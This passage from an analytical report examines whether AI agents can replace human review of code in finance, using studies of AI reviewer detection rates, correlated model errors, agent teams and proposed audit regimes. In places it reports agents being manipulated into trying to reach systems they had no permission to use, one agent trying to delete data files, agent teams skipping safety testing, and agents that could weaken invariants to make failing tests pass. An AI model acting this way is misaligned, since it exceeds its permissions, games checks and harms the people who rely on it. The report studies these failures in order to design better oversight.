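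The exceptions are hard to reconcile with the premise that people only rubber-stamp machine-written code, because if that is true, their approval adds little protection to a ledger either. Monperrus could reply that people would read carefully if they had less to read. This is plausible, but the experiments on reviewers did not test it.

### How many known bugs AI reviewers find

Newer research supports the claim about AI reviewers better than the paper does. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft tested agents on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the merge. The researchers did not tell the agents that the changes contained bugs.

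The best agent, which used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. A model from about five months earlier found 47.7%, so models released since the test may do better. Each of the best agent's reviews cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

| Reviewer | Bugs that people caught before the merge | Bugs that escaped human review | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
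| People | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Best agent | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The figures for human reviewers follow from how the researchers chose the bugs, so 50% is not a measured detection rate. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

The agent found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is a strong reason to add an agent to human review. But it missed a fifth of the bugs that the reviewers had caught. If a company that used both dropped its human reviewers, the share of all these bugs that went undetected would rise from 17.9% to 28.1%.

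The combined figure assumes that people review as well alongside an agent as they did alone, which may not be true. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones.

The first section's formula shows what this means for costs. If 0.5% of changes contain a defect that passed the tests, the agent's review pays for itself once an escaped defect would cost about $830. A $100 human review on top of it finds another 10.2% of the defects, so it pays only when the loss exceeds

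100 ÷ (0.005 × 0.102) ≈ $196,000.

If the human reviewer worked alone and found half the defects, the break-even loss would be $40,000. This supports Monperrus's argument that human review becomes harder to justify as agents improve, at least for a help page. A ledger fault can cost far more than $196,000, so on these assumptions a person should still read changes to the ledger.

Yang and colleagues also tested the agents on 800 changes from one large company's private code, which probably resembles a payment company's code more closely than the open-source projects do. Performance fell by up to 25.5%. In the private code, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowledge of the rest of the system or of how it behaves when it runs.

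In the open-source tests, the agents nearly always opened the faulty file but often failed to identify the fault. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because the change's description and a comment in the code both stated what the condition was supposed to do. An agent reviewing the refund code might similarly rely on a comment that says each shopper receives one refund.

Other benchmarks produced lower scores. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that the best systems tested, which used older models, caught about a third of known defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, caught 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A company that chose a reviewer for its useful comments could therefore get one that misses most defects. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that current agents identified about 40% of the issues in its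 test.

These tests provide little evidence about false alarms. Every change in the main test by Yang and colleagues contained a bug, so the results do not show how often an agent would object to a sound change. The best agent made about six comments per review. If any comment triggered human review, people might still have to review nearly every change. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that AI reviewers can reject correct code and accept faulty code.

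Pereira and colleagues advise companies to use agents to assist human reviewers, not to decide what gets merged. Yang and colleagues would let agents work alone only on narrow, low-stakes changes.

### Why independence matters

The most serious objection to the proposal, which Monperrus acknowledges, is that the agent that reviews the code may miss the same defects as the agent that wrote it. Monperrus replies that companies can use specialised models to check security, and can guard against missed defects in general by accepting a change only if several independent agents all approve it.

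How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two miss the same defects. Suppose each misses 30%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. If they miss exactly the same defects, both miss 30% and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes,

share missed by both = 0.3² + r × 0.3 × 0.7,

where r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With r = 0.5, both miss 19.5%, more than twice as much as with unrelated errors.

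The same problem arises between writer and reviewer. In the refund example, an agent may write code that doesn't handle a merchant's software sending the same request twice. A reviewer built on the same model may miss this error, even if it is good at finding bugs in human-written code. A benchmark of human-written bugs would then overstate how well it reviews machine-written code.

Monperrus also proposes training agents to flag uncertainty so that a person can take over. But if an agent shares the writer's misunderstanding, nothing would prompt it to flag the code. A specialised security model may detect an SQL injection that the writer missed, but its security training would not cover a contract term that lets a bank keep a fee.

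People and agents seem to miss fairly different bugs. In the test by Yang and colleagues, both missed 17.9% of the bugs, compared with the 14% expected if their misses had been unrelated. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a 2025 study of test generation that also suggests this, in which the errors of machine-written checks clustered tightly while human errors were widely spread.

### Programs that fail together

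Engineers faced this question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, without discussing the work with each other, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. When run on a million random inputs, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight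 & Leveson Experiment* described it as a test of one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. The method can still be useful when failures are partly related.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They collected 48 working programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Programs from different agents, or in different languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs.

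Ron and colleagues still recommend the method, because taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the average for single programs is about 173. Voting is good at overruling one bad program, but it cannot correct a mistake that two of the three share.

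*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% when all five came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted value. Changing the instructions made almost no difference, so telling a second copy of a model to think differently may not make its failures independent.

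Language models also share errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Nogueira and colleagues found instead that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, so it is unclear whether the problem will grow as models improve.

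In a more recent legal test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. These results weaken the case for majority voting more than the case for Monperrus's rule that all the reviewing agents must approve a change. Under that rule, one agent can block a change even if the others approve it, whether it has found a real problem or is mistaken.

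### Whether a different model helps

Yang and colleagues tested something close to Monperrus's panel of reviewers. They had three different models review each change and another agent combine the results. On bugs that had escaped human review, the combined review found 52.8%, compared with 49.0% for the best of the three models alone. If the models had missed bugs independently, together they would have found about 86%. The combining agent may explain some of the shortfall, because it could discard correct findings and the researchers counted only its first five comments. But three reviews by a single model found about as many bugs, 53.6%, so mixing models brought no clear benefit.

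A smaller experiment, reported in Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), was more favourable. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than from using different models. Song also excluded one run because its records might not have been genuine model output, and could not verify the other same-model records.

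Review by a different model can also make the code worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model wrote solutions, and a reviewing model could rewrite them but not run them.

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
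| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably, so review by the same model can help. But when it reviewed Claude's solutions, it broke 13 correct programs and repaired only three. A reviewer that could only comment would do less damage, and a company's tests would catch some of the broken code. The best result with a second model, 89.7%, was slightly below Claude's result with no reviewer. A payment company may gain more from using a better model to write the code than from adding a second model to review it.

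### Agents that leave the checking to others

Adding agents can also weaken checking, because each may leave it to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers, that used the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

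With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients. Even when they noticed, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, these differences in behaviour statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

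Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Requiring the programmers to report concerns to the manager did not solve the problem either. It usually helped to name one agent as safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification.

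This points to a risk in Monperrus's plan to involve people only when an agent raises a concern, because an agent that never tests the whole system may miss the problem. At Block and Intercom, separate agents check different aspects of each change. In the refund example, one agent might check the card-security rules and another the calculation, without either sending the same request twice. A payment company could make one agent responsible for testing the whole process, from purchase to refund, and let it block the merge.

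The study measured how agents chose between safety and cost, not how many bugs reviewers missed, so it is only indirect evidence about code review. The results also varied by task. When the agents built a program to recommend news articles, teams of Mythos Preview agents scored only 3 points lower on safety than single agents, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gaps less clearly. The study tested only Anthropic models.

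### What an approver supplies besides detection

A human approver can also be held accountable for a change. An agent cannot lose its job or answer to a regulator as a responsible officer, but a firm could name a manager who is accountable for every change the agents approve, without requiring the manager to read the changes. Customers and regulators would then know whom to question after a failure.

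Whether this prevents failures depends on the manager's powers. A manager who can demand better tests, restrict what agents may change and halt releases has both a reason and the means to reduce defects. A manager who is accountable for a thousand changes a week but lacks these powers can do little to prevent defects. In its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the vendor Certavixx Technologies warns that human oversight can exist formally after it has decayed into routine approval. The company also argues that AI systems that monitor other AI systems need separate accountability, and that sharing models or data with the systems they monitor weakens the check.

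Naming a manager does not supply knowledge of the business. In the earlier Stripe example, the reviewer had to know that the contract let a bank keep the conversion fee. A manager who never looks at the change cannot notice the conflict, but may not need to read the code, since a one-sentence description of the new refund policy would be enough. Reading a description can catch a mistaken request, but not code that does something different from its description, as with the double refund. Firms can also write down such knowledge for their agents, as Yang and colleagues recommend, but only if somebody remembers that the contract matters.

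An approver also needs the authority to refuse. Software can block a merge, but the author may be able to try again. Monperrus calls agents' reviews deterministic, while Yang and colleagues note that agents' behaviour varies. Suppose a reviewer misses a given bug 28.1% of the time and each attempt is unrelated to the last. An author who submitted the same faulty change up to five times would then have a

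1 − 0.719⁵ ≈ 81%

chance of getting it past the reviewer. The real chance is probably lower, because a model that finds a bug once will often find it again. A human reviewer would also remember having refused the change. A firm can give an agent's refusal similar force by keeping it in place until someone outside the author's team lifts it. That person would have to understand the objection, which will often mean reading the code in dispute.

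## Proposed testing and audit regimes

A human or AI reviewer has to notice a fault by reading the code. Testing runs the code and compares the result with the expected one, so it works even on changes that nobody has read. Several proposals for finance would therefore rely more on testing and on independent checks of how well firms test.

### A transfer with a fee

Suppose Alice sends Ben $100 through a payment app that charges the sender 1%. Alice starts with $300, Ben with $20 and the app's fee account with nothing. Afterwards Alice should have $199, Ben $120 and the fee account $1.

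An ordinary test checks those three numbers. Somebody has to work them out beforehand, and they cover only this transfer. An invariant is a weaker test oracle, because it does not give the right answer, but a tester can apply it to any transfer. The app needs at least these:

- Money is conserved. The three balances add up to $320 before and after.
- No balance falls below its limit, which for Alice is zero.
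- The app charges for a repeated request only once, however often Alice's phone sends it.

Different faults break different invariants.

| Fault | Money conserved | Limits respected | Charged once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app rounds the fee up when it charges Alice and down when it credits itself | Broken | Holds | Holds |
| Two transfers of $200 run at the same moment, and each finds $300 in Alice's account | Holds | Broken | Holds |
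| Alice's phone resends the request and the app pays twice | Holds | Holds | Broken |
| The app charges 10% instead of 1% | Holds | Holds | Holds |

All three invariants miss the last fault, which would overcharge every customer. A fourth invariant, that the fee matches the published rate, would catch the fault, but only if somebody thought to write that invariant.

### Searching for a transfer that breaks an invariant

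The simplest way to use an invariant is property-based testing, which generates thousands of random transfers and checks the invariant after each one. This finds the rounding fault quickly. A 1% fee on $100 is exactly $1, so the ordinary test passes. On $10.50 the fee is 10.5 cents, and if the app charges Alice 11 cents and credits itself with 10, a cent disappears. Only one amount in a hundred produces a fee in whole cents, so almost any random amount could expose the problem.

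How well this works depends on how the generator chooses its cases. Suppose the code reads both balances, calculates the new ones and saves them one after the other. If Alice sends $100 to herself, the code saves her balance as $199 and then overwrites it with $400. A generator that picks both parties from ten accounts will try a self-transfer about once in ten tests. One that picks from a million accounts has only a 1% chance of trying it in 10,000 tests.

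Random transfers alone will probably not find the double payment, which needs something to go wrong at a particular moment. For example, the app might save the transfer and crash before it records the request as complete. Alice's phone gets no reply and sends the request again, and the app pays Ben a second $100. Engineers can look for such moments using simulation with injected faults, which runs the servers, their disks and the network between them inside one program. That program can crash a server between any two steps, lose a message or deliver it twice. If the simulator derives all its random choices from a single starting number, engineers can reproduce a failure exactly by reusing that number.

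Simulations can run for days, but Stripe allows at most two rounds of tests for a change written by one of its coding agents, called minions. A company would therefore probably run a short simulation before each merge and a longer one continuously on the merged code. The longer simulation might find a fault only after it had affected customers.

Replay uses the old version of the program as the oracle. The company records real requests, runs them through both versions on machines that cannot move money, and compares the results. Suppose a change is meant to cut the fee to 0.8% for businesses, which sent 60,000 of a million recorded transfers. The results should differ only for those 60,000. If they also differ for 400 others, somebody needs to find out why.

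Replay would catch the 10% fee without anyone writing an invariant for it. Comparing old and new prices, which could have prevented Moonwell's loss, works on the same principle. But replay cannot find a fault that both versions share, and a new product has no past traffic to replay. The recordings also contain customers' data, which a company will usually have to disguise before using. Disguising it may remove the unusual values that make programs fail.

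Gradual release, which Meta uses, can include an automatic rollback as soon as an invariant breaks. The difficulty is that a small release may not last long enough to reveal a rare fault. Suppose the app handles a million transfers a day, sends 1% of them to the new version for an hour, and has a fault that affects one transfer in 10,000. The new version handles about 417 transfers, and the chance that the fault appears at all is

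1 − 0.9999⁴¹⁷ ≈ 4%.

If a fault affects one transfer in 10,000, the rule of three gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 30,000 transfers. A system that handles a million transfers a day and sends 1% of them to the new version would take three days to reach that number. During a gradual release, the old and new versions also run side by side. If they record completed requests in different formats, the old version may not recognise a request that the new one has already paid. Knight Capital's losses began with a similar mismatch between old and new code, and its rollback made them worse.

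### Proof

A machine-checked proof covers every possible transfer instead of a sample. For an amount x and a fee f, the code should set the new balances to

A′ = A − x − f, B′ = B + x, F′ = F + f.

Adding these gives A′ + B′ + F′ = A + B + F, so the code conserves money whatever x and f are. The proof works only if the three accounts are different, and a proof checker, which is a program that verifies each step, will reject it unless that assumption is stated. Whoever writes the proof then has to consider what happens when Alice pays herself, which a tester might never have done.

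The checker accepts only valid steps, so it does not matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. The proof is still limited in what it establishes. The one above also holds for a 10% fee, because f can be any value. It also concerns ideal numbers, while a computer stores balances in a fixed amount of space and may turn one that grows too large into a negative number. An engineer can include that limit in the proof, but has to know that it matters.

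### A ledger database and a trading venue

TigerBeetle, a database for recording financial transactions, is a well-documented example of simulation testing. Its developers run a group of its servers inside a simulator that injects crashes, lost messages and damaged storage. Jepsen, a firm that specialises in finding database faults, tested it independently in 2025, although TigerBeetle's maker paid for the work.

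Jepsen found that TigerBeetle withstood damaged storage exceptionally well, even when the damage affected every server's files. TigerBeetle's simulator injects this kind of fault, which suggests that the simulation worked. But Jepsen also found seven crashes, several of them during version upgrades, and no way to recover a server that had lost all its data.

Two further faults produced wrong information. The more important one meant that searches with several conditions could omit matching records. Balances were still right, but a payment company that used such a search to add up its fees could have got too low a total. TigerBeetle's developers had already tested these searches on random data, but their generator did not produce the patterns that triggered the fault, much as a generator choosing from a million accounts would rarely try a transfer from an account to itself. They fixed the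 fault after Jepsen reported it.

In *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (2017), Grant Passmore and Denis Ignatovich described applying proof to a private trading venue run by the Swiss bank UBS. They built a mathematical model from the bank's public description of how it ranked orders, then used their software to check whether the ranking was consistent. They found that order A could rank above B, and B above C, without A ranking above C. A matching engine that sorted orders by such a rule could treat the same orders differently depending on where it started.

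A tester who compared orders two at a time would have missed the inconsistency, which appears only when three are compared. However, Passmore and Ignatovich analysed the published rules rather than the venue's code, so they could not show whether the running program followed those rules or had other faults. They also had an interest in the result, because their company sells the software.

### Who decides what is correct

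All of these methods compare the program with somebody's idea of correct behaviour. If the idea is wrong, more testing only confirms the mistake.

Suppose that under the app's terms the fee comes out of the amount sent, so Alice should pay $100 and Ben should receive $99. An engineer asks an agent to "add a 1% fee to transfers". The agent assumes the sender pays the fee on top and writes code that charges Alice $101. If it also writes the tests, they will check for $101. Testing with random transfers and simulated crashes won't reveal the error, and a proof that the sender always pays the amount plus the fee will be valid. A different model may make the same mistake, since models share many errors and it would be reading the same ambiguous sentence.

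Finding the mistake requires information that did not pass through the agent, such as the app's terms or possibly the old version of the program. Daily reconciliation, in which a company compares its own records with its bank's, can reveal a payment that the bank made twice. It would not reveal the misplaced fee if the bank had moved the wrong amounts exactly as the company instructed, because the two sets of records would match.

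People may also do more good by reading the invariants than by reading the code. A payment company might merge thousands of changes in a week without changing the rule about who pays a fee. An accountant who cannot program could check a page of such rules in plain language, though an engineer would still have to check that the tests implement them correctly. Agents should need approval from someone outside the team that wants the change before they can edit the rules. Otherwise, they could make a failing test pass by weakening the invariant behind it.

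A company can also check its tests through mutation testing, in which a program makes small deliberate changes to the code, such as turning 1% into 10%, and reruns the tests. If they still pass, a check is missing. If the tests catch 180 of 200 such changes, they detect 90% of the planted faults. This rate is more informative about the tests than the coverage figures that Coinbase uses as a condition for AI access. But mutation testing treats the existing code as correct, so it cannot reveal that the agent charged the wrong person.

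### A speed limit for machine-written code

Bulda and Degtiarenko's proposed speed limit for regulated finance, mentioned in the first section, would require a developer to consciously review "every element" of the generated code and take responsibility for it. They also want firms to plan testing early and continue it throughout development, covering security, resilience and auditability as well as correct results.

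The limit may be less strict than it sounds. Suppose a developer can carefully read 300 lines an hour and has eight hours a week to do so. If both the developer and a colleague must read every line, each developer can produce 1,200 lines a week. The Coinbase engineers who used Mux each merged about nine pull requests a week in April 2026, so they could have stayed within 1,200 lines if their changes averaged no more than about 130 lines.

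Reviewers who read every line can still miss faults. Bulda and Degtiarenko themselves list biases that affect reviewers, including automation bias and inattentional blindness, which is failing to see something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. Participants in the experiments described earlier read short changes with no other changes waiting, and still missed many planted defects. A speed limit would stop people from approving code they had no time to read, but it would not replace the tests.

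The article's evidence that firms have already gone too fast comes from a survey of 200 technology leaders by CloudBees, which sells software for testing and releasing code. The survey found a 92% level of confidence in AI-generated code, yet 81% of respondents had seen more production problems linked to it. This is worrying, but these are leaders' impressions, and a company that writes more code with AI should expect more problems linked to that code even if the code's quality is unchanged. The article also mentions that Europe's financial supervisors judged that 2025's major technology incidents had a limited effect on clients and transactions.

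Bulda and Degtiarenko limit their proposal to professional developers who can judge the code they generate, arguing that code generated by people without that expertise has no place in regulated systems. Armstrong has said that Coinbase's nontechnical teams now put code into production, which suggests that the proposal omits an important case.

Exactpro, their employer, would gain if exchanges did more testing, and the article ends by describing the company's services. Exactpro would gain less from the speed limit, since slower coding leaves less to test. The article appeared in Focus, the magazine of the World Federation of Exchanges, with a note that it does not necessarily reflect the federation's views. It is therefore a supplier's proposal, not the exchange industry's policy.

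In a July 2026 article in the trade newspaper American Banker, Yadav proposes changing how banks and processors verify code, rather than how fast they write it. The new methods should establish that changes are both safe and stable, which are different goals. An app that charges a customer twice may be stable, in that it answers every request promptly, while one that crashes before moving any money is unstable but loses nothing. Invariants mostly address safety, and gradual release is better suited to stability.

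### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The broadest proposal is the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation report published on 10 June 2026. It sets out 12 practices for all kinds of financial institutions, including practices on accountability, testing and human oversight. The board describes them as a menu, not an international standard, and expects more from large institutions and in critical uses of AI.

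The report contains little about machine-written code. The board warns that defective AI-generated code could make systems unavailable or damage their data, but elsewhere it presents coding tools mainly as a way to raise productivity. In one case study, about 80% of an insurer's developers adopted an AI tool that wrote six million lines of code in 2025. The case study omits the number of defects in the code and how the insurer checked it.

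The board considers it "essential" that audit, evaluation, risk management and testing remain separate from development teams. It is discussing AI systems that institutions adopt, but the same reasoning applies when an agent writes software. A payment company that followed the principle would not let the agent that wrote a refund change also decide which tests the change must pass. The report also lists the belief that involving a person ensures effective oversight among common misconceptions.

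The Financial Stability Board (2026) took comments on its draft practices from bank associations, technology companies and individuals until 22 July, and published the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the board kept the practices voluntary and added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. It also describes a life insurer's tests, in which people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

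According to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. For code, this resembles risk-based review, and it also depends on recognising which changes are risky. The board also dropped a guideline that institutions should treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals unexpectedly. This is a reason to be cautious about Block's description of its agents as teammates. After a colleague has made a hundred good changes, a manager knows roughly what kind of mistake to expect from them, but an agent with the same record may next make a different kind of mistake.

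### Responses that asked for independent assurance

Some respondents to the consultation wanted firms to prove that their controls work. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) proposed that people independent of the developers should give a written conclusion on every important or high-risk use of AI. The conclusion would state which system they examined, what they tested, what risks remain, who is accountable and which changes would require a new assessment. Outside assessors would do the work if a firm lacked the skills, independence or access to evidence.

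For a coding agent, the requirement to reassess after a change could matter most. AIUC's triggers for reassessment include a new model, new instructions and new tools. A payment processor that examined its agent carefully in June and moved it to a different model in September would have to re-examine whatever the switch affected. Certavixx Technologies made a similar argument, adding that reviews at fixed dates come too late after a sudden change and waste effort when nothing has changed.

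AIUC illustrates its proposal with an agent that tries to issue an unauthorised refund. The firm limits which tools the agent can use and how much it can pay out, logs each action, and has an independent tester try to make the agent break the limits. These controls are sensible for an agent that pays refunds itself, but they would not stop the double refund in the first section, where the agent only writes code and the processor's own system makes the payments after the merge. The refund system would need limits too, such as refusing to refund more than the customer paid.

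AIUC advises firms to rely on records of what an agent did rather than on its written reasoning, which may not match how it reached its result. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests logging that reasoning where possible. An investigator can follow both recommendations by treating the reasoning as a clue and the record of files changed and tests run as the evidence.

Certavixx argued that a menu of practices lets a firm offset weakness in one area with strength in another. It wants minimum requirements that apply whatever a firm's strengths elsewhere, and its examples of unacceptable gaps include an untested emergency stop. Knight Capital's failure supports this argument, because better documentation would not have compensated for the lack of an automatic limit on its positions. Certavixx also pointed out that all the consultation's case studies were successes and asked for at least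 one failure.

An individual respondent, Chipo P, warned that an institution which uses AI both to produce and to check its documents has created a closed loop. The response recommends fixed, rule-based checks that are independent of the AI system and run before its output enters official records. It is mainly about compliance documents and uses the respondent's own related project as a case study, but the idea also applies to ledgers. A ledger database can refuse any entry whose debits and credits do not match, no matter who or what wrote the program that sent it. It would still accept a duplicate refund, because the debits and credits match, unless it also refused repeated requests.

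Some respondents would gain business from their own proposals. AIUC's example uses AIUC-1, a set of controls named after the company, and Certavixx sells services in the same field. This interest is a reason to ask whether outside assessors would find more than a firm's own auditors could, though it does not make the proposals wrong. The responses include no measurements that would answer the question.

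This kind of assurance also concerns the agent and the process around it. An assessor who tested a coding agent thoroughly in June would still not know how many defects were in the thousands of changes it made in July.

### A random audit of unreviewed changes

One way to find out is to pick some of the unreviewed changes at random and have people read them properly. Suppose that 0.5% of these changes are defective and that a careful reader notices half the defects. Each reading then has a 0.25% chance of finding one, and the chance of finding at least one in n readings is

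1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.5)ⁿ.

This reaches 95% at about 1,200 readings. At the $100 a review assumed in the first section, the audit would cost $120,000. The number of readings needed hardly depends on how many changes the company makes. For a company that merged 10,000 unreviewed changes a week, 1,200 would be less than 1% of a quarter's total.

Finding one defect would establish only that the rate is not zero, which nobody doubted. An estimate of the rate is more useful. On these assumptions the readers would find three defects on average. If they found exactly three, the best estimate would be

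3 ÷ (1,200 × 0.5) = 0.5%,

but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 1.5%. If they found none, the company could be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.5%.

That confidence depends on what share of defects the readers notice. If they notice only 20%, finding none is compatible with a defect rate of up to 1.25%, and the audit would need 3,000 readings to achieve what the original plan was meant to. The company can measure the readers' detection rate by planting known defects among copies of the sampled changes. If they find 20 of 40, the rate is probably between 35% and 65%. Planted defects may be easier to notice than real ones, so this range could overstate how well the readers detect real defects.

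Two people can also read the same sample separately to estimate how many defects both missed. Suppose one finds four defects and the other finds three, including two that the first also found. The second reader found half of the first reader's defects. If the second reader also found half of all the defects, the sample contains about six, and both readers missed one of them. As with AI reviewers, the estimate is too low if the two readers tend to miss the same defects.

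An audit of this size could not show whether the company's unreviewed changes are worse than its reviewed ones. The company would have to audit both groups to find out. If 0.5% of the reviewed changes and 1% of the unreviewed ones are still defective after the merge, and readers notice half the defects, the formula used for Vercel's trial requires about 9,400 changes from each group. At $100 per change, the audit would cost nearly $1.9 million.

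The audit also could not rule out a rare disaster. If one change in 10,000 contains a fault that could cost $10 million, 1,200 readings have about a 6% chance of finding such a fault. The company would need roughly 60,000 readings for a 95% chance. It can improve the odds where losses would be largest by reading a higher share of changes to code that the ledger depends on, but it would then need to weight the results when estimating the overall rate. It would also have to identify that code, and it could overlook programs like the one that built tables at Zengin.

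The company should choose the sample after the merge, so that authors cannot take special care with the changes they know somebody will read. The readers should come from outside the author's team and see the requirement as well as the code. They should record defects by type. If they find three missing checks for repeated requests, for example, the company should add an invariant test for that defect, which would then cover every later change, including those that nobody reads.

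An audit of merged code happens after release, so the faults it finds may already have cost money. It measures whether a policy of skipping review is working, but it protects customers only from the harm a fault would have done after the audit found it. It does not satisfy rules that require review or approval before release, and it is a weak defence against fraud. If a dishonest developer hid code that steals money in one unreviewed change, the chance that an auditor would examine that change would be less than 1%.
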